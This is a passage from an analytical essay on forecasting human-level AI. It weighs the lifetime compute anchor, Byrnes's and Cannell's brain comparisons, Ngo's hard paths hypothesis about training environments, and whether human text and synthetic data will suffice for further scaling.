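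The claim becomes irrefutable only if the factor has no upper limit, and the other anchors suggest where to set one. A factor of 10⁷ gives 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to Cotra's 10³¹ for a brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback. Anyone who needs a factor that large is defending the neural network anchor, and should no longer claim that HLMI comes soon after training compute matches that of a human lifetime. With a factor of about 10¹⁷, the lifetime anchor would equal the evolutionary one.

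Testing a factor of one million would take 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1,200 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that about four and a half years after Grok 4, around the end of 2029. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips. Without that third, compute would grow about threefold a year and the test would move to early 2032. Better algorithms would make the test possible sooner.

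An optimist who names a limit now can be proved wrong within a few years. But any limit based on the results so far is partly a guess about the next result. An independent estimate of how much slower machines learn than people would be a better basis for the limit.

### What a child receives and what a network receives

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million by age 18. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which is 1,700 times as many. Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 80,000 times the child's total.

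The gap is much larger than the 100 lifetimes that Cotra calculated for GPT-3, because her conversion treats every second of life, including sleep, as a second of reading. The gap narrows if the human total includes reading as well as speech. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the links between brains and deep learning, estimated in 2022 that an adult has taken in about a billion tokens from all sources. On that estimate, GPT-3 was trained on 300 times as many tokens as an adult has taken in, and Llama 3 on 15,000 times as many.

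The comparison reverses if we count everything the senses deliver. Cannell estimated that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits of already compressed data per second. Over 18 years, that is almost 6 × 10¹⁵ bits. GPT-3's training text contained 3 × 10¹² bits, at around 10 bits per token, so by this measure the child received about 2,000 times as much data as the network.

Most of those bits probably matter little for general intelligence. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of them and learns almost nothing. People born blind miss nearly all of this visual input and can still become lawyers and mathematicians, which suggests that the volume of visual data can't explain why children need so few words. But blind people do have touch, hearing and the chance to act on things and learn from the results, and any of these might matter more than its size in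 bits suggests.

Comparing totals also distorts the head-start factor, because the totals depend on more than learning ability. Language models learn dozens of languages and large parts of medicine and law, so some of their extra data goes toward knowledge that no single person has. Developers also choose how much data to use. Llama 3 was trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3, but networks didn't become 50 times worse at learning in between. A head-start factor based on these totals would have grown with developers' budgets. To measure the gap in learning ability, researchers would need to compare how much data each learner needs to acquire the same skill.

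Some of the gap comes from training habits. When text is plentiful, improving a model usually takes the least computation if it sees more text once, so developers had little reason to get more out of each word. In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford limited a language model to 200 million tokens, similar to the amount of speech a child hears, but did not limit computation. They trained on the text many times, penalised large parameter values much more heavily, enlarged the network, and combined the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that, with enough computation, these methods would match standard training on about five times as much data.

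This trades computation directly for data, as the optimist needs, but the gain is small compared with a gap of 300-fold or more. Even two further improvements of the same size would bring the total gain to only about 125-fold, and they might not combine.

### Whether scale can replace what evolution built in

The genome limits how much a newborn can inherit. Cotra puts the size of the human genome at about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, and mice have about as many base pairs as humans. GPT-3's training text contained roughly 500 times as many bits as the human genome. If a newborn's head start consisted of facts about faces, objects and grammar, a network could plausibly learn the equivalent from a large dataset, with a modest amount of extra training at the beginning.

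But a small amount of information can take a very long search to find. A ten-character password takes up a few bytes, but guessing it may take longer than a lifetime. Evolution arrived at the human genome by testing an enormous number of organisms, and we can infer very little about how much searching that took from the genome's size.

It also matters whether the genome stores knowledge, such as knowledge of objects, or a better rule for learning. A network can learn about objects late and still learn well, so a developer can make up for that head start by training a network once and copying the result into every later system. But a system without the better learning rule needs extra training for every skill it acquires, and it might never meet the part of the HLMI definition that concerns learning new work quickly.

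Cotra thought that scale might solve this second problem too. Training a network on many different tasks can teach it to pick up a new one from a few examples, with no further change to its parameters. In 2020 she saw little clear evidence of this ability, and suggested that existing networks might be too small for it. Language models have since become good at following a few examples in a prompt, but they lose what they learn this way when the prompt ends, whereas people keep what they learn and build on it for years.

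Networks also benefit from training on text. People with evolved brains wrote it, so it reflects human ideas about which differences matter and what tends to cause what. A network that learns to predict text gets some of the results of evolution without repeating evolution's search. This is probably the best reason to think the head-start factor is small for language models, but it applies only to what people write down, and they seldom explain things that every reader has known since infancy.

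### Byrnes on brain-like algorithms

Some of Cotra's reasons for a large factor, such as how much data today's networks need, apply only to deep learning. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, asked what would follow if human intelligence came from a fundamentally different learning algorithm that people could understand but had not yet discovered. He assumed this for the sake of argument and said he was not fully confident in it.

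If the hard paths hypothesis is true, Cotra's objections to the lifetime anchor mostly no longer apply. The amount of data that deep networks need is irrelevant, because a machine running the brain's algorithm should learn about as quickly as a brain does from the same experience. The argument from markets also fails, because companies could not have used an algorithm nobody knew.

Byrnes also argues that comparing artefacts with natural objects counts the same inefficiency twice. Running 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on ordinary chips takes roughly 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts, so the estimate already assumes 10,000 times the brain's power. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human artefacts are inefficient would imply 200 megawatts, which he considers unjustified.

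He expects a factor well below 1. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, 30 neurons wired in a loop might produce a regular rhythm that a programmer could get from one line of code containing a sine function. Byrnes reads Carlsmith's figure as the computation needed to simulate the neurons, and engineers who understood the algorithm could skip most of that work. He considered it plausible (a probability above 25 percent) that training such a system would cost less than $10 million. He gave similar odds that it would be in wide industrial use within ten years of the discovery.

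The charge of double counting is correct under Byrnes's assumption but not for deep learning. Carlsmith's conversion accounts for inefficient chips but not for a learning method that needs more experience than the brain does, and deep learning may be such a method. Byrnes's case for a factor far below 1 is also weaker than the calculator example suggests. Carlsmith's central estimate already includes only 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal that arrives at a synapse, which is closer to a summary of the neuron than to a transistor-by-transistor simulation, so there may be less waste to remove.

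The main question is whether the undiscovered algorithm exists. Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, which is some evidence that it does. Against it, brain-imaging studies that Cannell cites found that language models and the brain's language areas form similar internal representations, and that the best models predict nearly all of the predictable variation in some recordings. But different learning methods can produce similar representations if they learn from the same language, so these studies don't show that the brain learns by anything like gradient descent.

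Byrnes still held this view in 2025, when he argued in a post, *Foom & Doom 1*, that a simpler and far more powerful approach remains to be found. As evidence that language models were not yet AGI, he noted that none was close to founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. This is a fair test of HLMI, which includes the work of startup founders. But failing it doesn't show that the brain uses a secret algorithm, because a language model that fails now might pass after more training.

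Even if Byrnes is right, that does little to support optimism about current deep learning, because the lifetime anchor would be a good guide to the computation needed by a different method. The MTAIR model allows for this by applying the same anchor to two other routes, one that borrows from cognitive science and one that imitates the brain's low-level processes. In the model, both routes require a scientific discovery as well as hardware, and the training runs of the past six years are little help in predicting when that discovery will come.

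### Cannell on brains and networks

Cannell takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks brains and deep networks are similar enough that, in both, the ability of a well-designed learning system depends mainly on its net training computation. For a network, this is the computation used in training, and for an animal, it is the brain's computation per second multiplied by the time the animal takes to mature. He calculated it for 17 brains, parts of brains and networks, including those below.

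| Brain or network | Net training computation | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Simple movement and feeding |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Flight, navigation, foraging |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Labels images |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunting, play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Tools, planning |
| VPT | 5 × 10²² | Plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Writes text |
| Human | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

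Cannell's figure for a human is higher than the lifetime total above because he equated the brain with 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on current hardware and counted about 30 years. He saw no need for a separate head-start factor because he considered the human brain a standard primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and thought the time since our ancestors split from other apes was too short for evolution to invent a major new component. He extrapolated the growth in computation to predict systems as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032.

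The ordering looks impressive because it spans 14 orders of magnitude and more capable systems tend to be lower in the table, but the rankings depend on judgement. For example, AlexNet scores higher than a bee, although it can only label pictures and a bee can fly home. Cannell compares such specialists with the matching part of a brain, which is reasonable but gives him some freedom to choose comparisons that fit. He also selected the examples himself, though he says he did so before doing the calculations.

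Later models test Cannell's rule on data he couldn't have fitted it to. GPT-4's training used about twice the computation he estimated for a human, and Grok 4's about 50 times. If ability were simply proportional to training computation, Grok 4 should have been well past human level in 2025. But Cannell wrote that new algorithms might be necessary, and that computation would remain the likely obstacle until projects exceeded the brain by several orders of magnitude. The dates he predicted also haven't passed yet. With these qualifications, his rule is as consistent with HLMI at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10²⁸, which is about the range that Cotra reached with her head-start factor.

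The rule is also unreliable for ranking networks against each other. According to backslashN, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than a fifth of Grok 4's computation, and some of them were among the most capable in the world. Better methods explain this, and Cannell's rule does assume an efficient learner. But because efficiency can change that much within a year or so, computation alone doesn't predict which of two systems is more capable.

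Some recent language models can't be used to test the rule. When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training computation from its benchmark scores. Ability will then appear to follow computation whether or not it does, so only models whose computation figures don't depend on benchmark scores can count as evidence.

The hardest animal case for Cannell is the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 37 billion cortical neurons to a human's 15 billion and may have more synapses in total. He replies that the whale matures about 50 percent faster, which shortens its training, but with more than twice the neurons, it would still get a similar amount of computation to a human. He therefore adds that the open ocean is a poor place to learn, with few chances to use tools, whereas humans learn from earlier generations through language. If that is the right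 explanation, a brain can have enough computation and still fall short because of its environment, and a training run of any size could fall short for the same reason.

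## The hard paths hypothesis

Cannell explained the pilot whale by arguing that the open ocean is a poor place to learn. Ngo had made a broader claim about environments two years earlier, in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. His hard paths hypothesis is that few training environments straightforwardly favour the development of general intelligence, even among complex ones with many separate tasks. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments do. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, most training runs will get stuck with a collection of narrow skills unless the environment has a special feature that prevents this. Researchers had suggested features such as competition among many agents, realistic simulations and particular kinds of human feedback.

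Ngo does not think anyone can define general intelligence precisely. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he described it to Filan from three angles: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. A system can memorise rules of thumb for a narrow domain, but it can't rely on memorisation when the tasks vary widely, the examples are few or the work takes months.

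### Advantage and path

Ngo assumes that developers are training a kind of network that would be generally intelligent with the right parameters. He then asks how much general systems outperform narrow ones in a given environment, and how easily training can reach a general system from random parameters. In the loss landscape, the advantage of generality is how much lower the loss is for general systems than for narrow ones. The path is favourable if the landscape mostly slopes down towards general systems and has few deep local minima on the way.

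In symbols, for an environment *E*, the advantage is

*G*(*E*) = (lowest loss of any narrow system in *E*) − (lowest loss of any general system in *E*)

Let *q*(*E*) be the chance that a training run in *E* ends with a general system. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments have both a large *G* and a high *q*. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare.

General intelligence gives no advantage in noughts and crosses. The board has fewer than 20,000 possible arrangements, so a program can play perfectly by looking up the best move for each one in a list.

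General intelligence can be hard for training to reach even where it would be the best solution. Suppose developers train a network on physics exams with new questions every time. Understanding physics would give the lowest loss, but it might require the network to represent the situation, keep track of what the question asks and reason in steps. If none of these abilities improves the answers without the others, gradient descent won't push the network towards any of them. It will push the network to learn which phrases often appear in correct answers, because that reduces the loss from the start. The network may then get stuck in a local minimum where its answers sound like a physicist's but it can't solve new problems.

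This depends on the method of search. A perfect optimiser would go straight to the lowest point in the landscape, so only the advantage would matter. Ngo assumes that developers will keep using something like stochastic gradient descent and, following Sutton's bitter lesson, will build few specific abilities into their networks. If they could build in the ability to reason, a worse environment would be enough.

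### Why success at games did not spread

Ngo's first piece of evidence is the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly chose tasks that seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to. Programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft acquired skills that were useless outside the game. This is related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess, are often easier for machines than tasks any toddler can do, such as picking up a toy.

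He attributes the pattern to what training rewards. The loss measures how well a network does on a particular task, and developers have no principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks it has never seen. Large networks can even memorise examples with random labels. Developers usually check for memorisation by testing a network on held-out examples, but these resemble the training examples. General intelligence requires generalising much further, as humans do when they do mathematics, which their ancestors did not evolve to do.

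Developers might try to close this gap by training on more kinds of task, though they could never include everything they want a general system to do. They can also use regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameter values. Ngo expected regularisation to help, but nobody knew whether it could turn an environment with hard paths into one with easy paths.

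Human evolution looks like an obvious counterexample, since nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce general intelligence. Our existence proves that a suitable environment is possible, but because of the observation selection effect that also weakens Moravec's argument, it does not show that such environments are common. It would be better evidence for easy paths if a careful look at our ancestors' circumstances turned up nothing special. He lists ten things that may have helped:

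- large social groups
- the calories in meat, especially cooked meat
- the need to coordinate while hunting
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- long childhoods and close ties with parents
- the benefits of teaching
- the benefits of noticing when someone breaks a norm
- dexterous fingers
- vocal ability
- sharp senses

If intelligence required all of these to come together, suitable environments will be difficult to design.

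The games are weaker evidence than they first appear. Chess programs lack general intelligence but beat every human, which suggests that generality gives little advantage in chess. We can infer almost nothing from this about environments where generality gives a large advantage, and the physics exam shows that those are where the path matters. The games do show that experts are bad at judging which tasks need general intelligence. Ngo also uses them this way, and suggests that anyone who thinks they have found the right tasks should ask why their judgement is better than earlier researchers'.

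The essayist Gwern Branwen had already offered a different account of narrow skill in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in May 2020. Gwern agrees that networks are "lazy" and learn shortcuts when they can, but argues that shortcuts require too much capacity when the data are varied enough. For example, there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could in principle store all the sums. There are a trillion ways to pair two numbers below 1,000,000, so a network of that size would do better to learn how to add. Gwern expects the same pressure to produce more general abilities when a network trains on enough different problems.

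Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, provides some support. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that agents trained on hundreds of levels learn to solve those levels and get worse at others, while agents trained on thousands begin to solve levels they have never seen. So more variety in training can turn memorisation into a skill that transfers. But new levels of a familiar game are very similar to the old ones, and Ngo's doubts are about transfer from one kind of work to another.

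### The enlarged animals

Ngo proposes a thought experiment to estimate how common easy paths are. In it, an animal species has as many neurons as a human, but its brain keeps its present size and weight and the extra neurons use no energy, so they add no physical burden. The animal's body stays fixed, and only the structure and contents of its brain can evolve. The experiment is repeated with other species, all kept away from humans, and runs for about a hundred million years, more than ten times as long as the human and chimpanzee lines have been separate. Ngo then asks how many species would have become intelligent enough to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

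If easy paths are common, many species should succeed. Ngo expects that almost all of them would evolve new mental abilities suited to their existing ways of life, but that most would never do science. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Language may not be very valuable even for social animals, since in his view no other species has even a rudimentary language. Some species lack the limbs to use complex tools, and others would soon become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would bring little benefit.

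A commenter on the post summarised the argument using elephants, long-lived social mammals with huge brains and a trunk that can handle objects, which never reached human-level intelligence. Ngo replied that the argument is about whether elephants *would* reach it. That they haven't is weak evidence, because if elephants had got there first, they would be asking the same question about primates. The pilot whale is weak evidence for the same reason. Human civilisation is only thousands of years old, so the first species to build a civilisation would probably find itself alone even if several others were a few million years away.

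Ngo cautions that the species in the experiment share ancestry. Chimpanzees are so closely related to humans that their result would almost repeat ours, and even distant relatives share some of our inheritance. For example, sexual selection, which is very old, might be essential for general intelligence. The limited storage capacity of DNA might also act as a kind of regularisation by preventing genomes from encoding too many narrow tricks. Every species in the experiment would have these advantages, but an artificial training environment would have them only if somebody added them.

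Shared ancestry weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. If 600 out of 1,000 species succeeded, they might all owe their success to one inherited feature, so the result would be poor evidence that artificial environments have easy paths. If only three succeeded, shared ancestry would not explain away the 997 failures, because those species would have failed despite whatever advantages they had in common.

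Holding the animals' bodies fixed introduces an error in the other direction, because a dolphin might fail only for lack of hands, while developers can connect a program to a keyboard or a laboratory robot. Nobody can run the experiment, so Ngo's low count is a judgement about animals, and someone who thinks intelligence is useful in most forms of social life could reasonably expect a higher one.

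### What the MTAIR model adds

Ngo treats the hypothesis as one uncertain claim. Eth and colleagues break it into several causes, each of which would make hard paths more likely. In their model, the hypothesis matters for both artificial evolution and deep learning.

One cause would be a hard step, a transition between the first neurons and human intelligence that never happens on the vast majority of planets with simple animals. If it happened on Earth because of an unusual environment, it counts towards the hard paths hypothesis rather than luck.

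Another possible cause is that intelligence needs a body. Supporters of this view, known as embodiment, argue that a system must act in a physical world, or a realistic simulation of one, to connect words with the things they refer to and to develop an intuitive sense of how objects behave. People may rely on that sense even in engineering and some mathematics. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, goes further. The MTAIR project's post *Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence* quotes him suggesting that intelligence may be tied to a particular set of senses and movements, environment and upbringing.

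Opponents reply that a network can learn about the physical world by training on text, images, video and sound together. A weaker argument for embodiment is that a body may be unnecessary in principle but necessary in practice, because environments that don't involve a body tend to be too simple to favour intelligence. This version is easier to defend, but the obstacle it describes is also easier to overcome, since a sufficiently rich environment without a body would be enough. The stronger version would rule out collections of text and pictures of any size.

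Ngo, a research engineer at DeepMind until 2020, later told the physicist Steve Hsu that the company's leaders had believed intelligence required "grounded, embodied data". Researchers there put agents in simulated worlds, some with other agents, and did surprisingly little work on language. Many tried to build on the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by having agents play more complex games against one another. This focus helps explain why multi-agent environments and realistic simulations were among the special features Ngo considered in 2020. It also illustrates his warning about experts, because the most general systems of the following years came from training on text.

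The need for a curriculum could also make paths hard. A curriculum presents tasks in a helpful order, as when a school teaches arithmetic before algebra. The final tasks stay the same, but success on the early ones gives the learner abilities it needs to learn the later ones. In the physics example, developers could first train the network to describe physical situations and then to solve one-step problems. If general intelligence requires a curriculum, developers must find the right order as well as the right tasks. Competition can sometimes supply the order automatically. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Researchers call this an autocurriculum.

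Finally, if small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level, a system slightly below that level can improve gradually, and fewer environments should leave it stuck. Eth and colleagues also think easy improvements would make it less likely that there are hard steps or that a body is needed.

*Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence* collects evidence on the hard paths hypothesis from evolution, the brain and machine learning. Intelligence seems to have risen much faster in our ancestors after they split from the chimpanzee line than in earlier primates. Unless selection for intelligence also became much stronger, evolution was probably not solving harder and harder problems. Small changes may also matter a great deal, since people with the same basic brain design differ in intelligence and stimulants sometimes improve thinking. On the other side, the economist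 Robin Hanson argues that if machine learning advanced in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. If they don't, that is some evidence that improvements are hard.

The model combines such clues with a naive Bayes classifier. This multiplies the starting odds by a number for each clue, which is how much more likely the clue would be if improvements were easy than if they were hard. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting odds are even, that the evidence from human evolution and from the brain each count two to one in favour of easy improvements, and that the citations count two to one against. The odds become

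1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

or a probability of about 67 percent.

The word "naive" refers to the assumption that the clues are independent, which may not hold here. If intelligence rose quickly in our ancestors because a standard primate brain got bigger, the evidence from evolution and from the brain is partly the same fact. Counting it once would bring the odds back to even. The evidence may also apply poorly to machines, because language appeared very late in human evolution, while AI systems have trained on it from a much earlier stage.

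Even strong evidence that improvements are easy near the human level would count against only part of the hypothesis. It would suggest that a system close to that level can improve further, but an environment that produces only narrow skills may never bring a system that close.

### Language and deliberate design

Unlike evolution, researchers can choose an environment because it makes general intelligence easier to reach. Ngo accepts that this difference is important and gives language as an example. Byrnes pointed out in a comment on the post that the abilities to speak and to understand speech each have to evolve before the other is useful. Technological society has a similar problem, because it requires abilities that may bring no benefit until such a society exists. Byrnes suspected that these chicken-and-egg problems were the reason evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence.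 An AI system that trains on human text avoids them, because the language already exists.

Ngo agreed and made a small change to his post, but he thought other important features could be much harder to supply. If flexible hands were essential because they made tools useful, developers would need a simulated world where an agent could handle objects almost without restriction. Even the best video games of 2020 fell far short of that. Teaching a system to do science might require thousands or millions of example theories, so that it learned to form theories instead of repeating known ones. Collecting them would take a long time, if it was possible at all.

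The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which features matter. Ngo's ten candidates alone allow 1,024 combinations, and he expected that there were others, since people understand human evolution so poorly. Designers needn't find the smallest sufficient set, an advantage he doesn't discuss. They can include every feature they know how to build and have the resources for, though this doesn't help with features they haven't thought of.

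### Whether environments were holding AI back

Gwern replied to Ngo that a shortage of environments was not limiting AI research in 2020. Nobody had struggled with Go for lack of a program that implemented the rules. Researchers had a standard set of 57 Atari games, some of which remained very difficult, and adding hundreds more would not have helped. OpenAI's Universe platform had turned a large number of games and websites into training tasks, and it had still failed. GPT-3's training had not gone through all of its text even once. New datasets did sometimes lead to progress, as the image collection ImageNet had, but researchers usually already had others they had not solved. Gwern doubted that they would ever have so much computation that their main problem was finding tasks difficult enough to use it on.

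Ngo answered that progress on existing tasks was the wrong measure, because a field can be far from solving its current benchmarks even if solving them all would not lead to general intelligence. He asked whether some other dataset would bring current methods significantly closer to general intelligence, and suggested marking the passages of good reasoning in GPT-3's training text. He conceded that the case for environments as a bottleneck was much weaker for 2020 than for the following decades.

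He also proposed a test. Suppose researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments will become a bottleneck unless someone works on them in the meantime. The largest known training run of 2025 used about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3, so this question, which was hypothetical in 2020, is now close to practical.

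Gwern's examples are good evidence that researchers in 2020 had more tasks than they could solve, but weak evidence against the hard paths hypothesis. If most environments lead only to narrow skills, a researcher could have thousands of them and still lack one that leads to general intelligence. Universe's failure is consistent with both views. The learning methods may have been too weak, as Gwern's argument implies, or a thousand games and websites may not together form an environment that favours general intelligence.

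### A poor environment or a poor method

Byrnes thought GPT-3's main flaw was its architecture. He expected that somebody would eventually invent a different architecture and learning algorithm suited to reasoning, and that training it on the same text would produce AGI. Ngo drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If a system can become so good at predicting text without being able to reason, then predicting text may not require reasoning, and a new algorithm trained on the same task might not learn to reason either. He compared this with the success of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, though he considered GPT-3 significantly weaker evidence.

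The comparison between Deep Blue and GPT-3 is flawed. We can conclude that a task is too easy to require an ability only when a system without that ability does about as well as any system could. Deep Blue beat the world champion, so winning at chess evidently doesn't require general reasoning. But GPT-3's predictions still had a lot of room to improve, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* noted that the model's loss was falling as predicted, with no sign of levelling off. Reasoning might have reduced the loss further.

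Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Ngo's post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, broadly shared Ngo's view of the task but did not rule out that simply making GPT-3 larger would lead to reasoning. Ngo allowed that future architectures might reason because they were more powerful in general, and disagreed with Byrnes only about whether developers would succeed by designing an architecture specifically for reasoning.

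Advantage and path make it possible to separate a poor environment from a poor method.

| Advantage of generality | Path with current methods | What could produce a general system |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Only a different environment |
| Large | Blocked | A different environment or a better search method |
| Large | Open | More computation |

In noughts and crosses, better search wouldn't help because there is no better strategy to find. In the physics example, developers could either add a curriculum, which changes the environment, or use an optimiser that escapes the local optimum, so it is equally correct to attribute the failure to the environment or to the optimiser.

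Ngo's definition covers the first two rows because he holds the search method fixed. The MTAIR model separates them less cleanly, because it has one input for the hard paths hypothesis and another, the method factor, for a search that gets stuck. A user thinking of the physics example could enter it under both and count one obstacle twice. To avoid this, the user can ask whether a much better optimiser would succeed with the same data. If it would, the problem belongs in the method factor.

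Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled in *The Second Half* (2025) that the company had planned to turn the digital world into training environments and solve them by reinforcement learning. The plan produced a strong Dota player and a skilful robotic hand, but the agents' skills in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao concluded that the missing ingredient was "priors" rather than the algorithm or the environment. By priors he meant the common sense and knowledge of language that a model acquires from text before it learns to act.

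In Ngo's terms, text is part of the training environment, so Yao's account supports him in one respect: games and simulations produced narrow skills, and changing the training data made a large difference. But it also counts against him, because most of the better data was already on the internet, and nobody had to work out which features of human evolution had mattered in order to get it.

Ngo and Shah had both begun to think easy paths more likely by the time they discussed the post. Shah said that the possibility of hard paths was a central reason he expected AGI later than others who thought deep learning would produce it. GPT-3 had come out about seven weeks before the post. It was general enough that he put more weight on the idea that designing an environment "won't be too hard", and he came to expect AGI sooner. Ngo said that GPT-3 had made the environment seem less important to him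 too. In 2022 he told Filan that neural networks had been improving for about 70 years with relatively few big changes in algorithms, and that scaling them up further might be enough to reach AGI.

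## Whether human text and built training tasks are enough

Since GPT-3, developers have trained models on trillions of words of human text and then on many tasks that a computer can grade. If easy paths are common, a model that improves at the tasks it practises should also improve at many others, because practice pushes it towards general ability. If easy paths are rare, each skill will need its own data, and practising algebra won't help a model book a flight.

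A simple ratio expresses the difference:

*T* = (average gain on unpractised tasks) / (gain on practised tasks)

If training raises a model's score by 40 points on the tasks it practised and by 10 on others, *T* is 0.25. The easy paths hypothesis predicts a *T* well above zero for many training environments, while the hard paths hypothesis predicts a *T* near zero for most of them. The hard paths hypothesis allows exceptions, so one environment with a high *T* would not refute it. Human text is the most important possible exception.

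### Why text might be an easy path

People used general intelligence to write proofs, court judgments and repair manuals, so a network that predicts these well may have to capture some of the reasoning behind them. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this argument as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer argues that to predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, a book about evolution, a model needs some grasp of the idea that natural selection acts on genes. The believer adds that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which is the kind of transfer the easy paths hypothesis predicts.

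Text may also provide its own curriculum. It contains simple patterns such as spelling, harder ones such as grammar, and very hard ones such as the next step of an argument, so gradient descent can nearly always improve the model's predictions of some of them.

Patel's sceptic replies that the product of intelligence is different from intelligence. Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and learning the theory does not make someone cleverer. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point by imagining a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, would reason its way to general relativity. They use the term "abstraction barrier" for the possibility that a system that learns from human concepts cannot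 form new ones from raw observation.

This objection to HLMI is weaker than it first appears, because no single person before Newton could have reached general relativity either. Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as an obstacle to superintelligence that might leave individual systems at about human level. Models have also gone beyond what people had written. The same report lists a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. But these results use concepts that mathematicians already had, so they are better evidence that models can reach new conclusions than that they can invent new concepts.

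Human text is limited as training data because people mostly write down finished work. A published paper leaves out the approaches that failed, and the minutes of a meeting don't record how the chair noticed that a deal was about to collapse. Trainees learn these things by watching and trying, but a model trained only on text can't learn them that way.

### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They excluded poor-quality text and allowed for models training usefully on the same text several times. They gave an 80 percent chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

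The date when human text runs out depends on how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of text. If they choose the division that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training computation, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text because a smaller model costs less to run. Using five times as much text relative to model size brings the date forward to 2027.

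A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 100 times larger than Grok 4's and equals about 80,000 human lifetimes of computation. So there is enough text to test head-start factors in the thousands and tens of thousands. Developers could go further by enlarging the model while keeping the amount of text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could provide the equivalent of up to 100 times more computation before the gains level off.

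The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated roughly the same amount in 2022 and predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, and because repeating data did less harm than they had assumed. The lower figure can't be a strict limit, since Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

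Other media contain more data. Bengio and colleagues estimate the stock of video at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, which makes an hour of video equivalent to an 86,000-word novel. But an hour of traffic camera footage contains far fewer ideas than a novel, and developers would need better methods to extract what is useful.

In 2023 Patel's sceptic argued that scaling would fail for lack of data. By a rough extrapolation, a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Under the revised estimate of available text, a run of that size would fall short by a factor of about 1,400, because the text needed grows only as the square root of the computation. The sceptic's larger error was to overestimate the computation required. Models were writing mathematical papers by 2026,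 when no company could afford close to 10³⁵ FLOP. The sceptic had extrapolated from text prediction alone, and developers had since found another way to improve models.

### What synthetic data adds

Synthetic data is training material that a computer produces, often a model's own output. That output contains only what the model has already learned, plus some random variation, so new information has to come from somewhere else. The usual source is a check on whether an answer is right.

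Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1 percent of the time. If it makes 100 attempts at one such problem, it has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one right. A program picks out the correct attempts, and developers train the model on them. The model might then succeed 10 percent of the time and can move on to harder problems. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers trained reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models had generated and a computer could verify.

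Without a check, the same procedure can make a model worse. Its mistakes enter the training data, and the next model learns them and adds its own. Researchers call this model collapse. Bengio and colleagues consider it a risk in creative writing, strategic planning and generating scientific hypotheses, where answers are hard or impossible to verify. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in relatively narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

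Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, reject the whole approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 podcast, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. This is a serious objection to simulating a hospital or a market, but a much weaker one for mathematics and code, where nothing needs to be simulated because the training tasks use real proofs and real programs.

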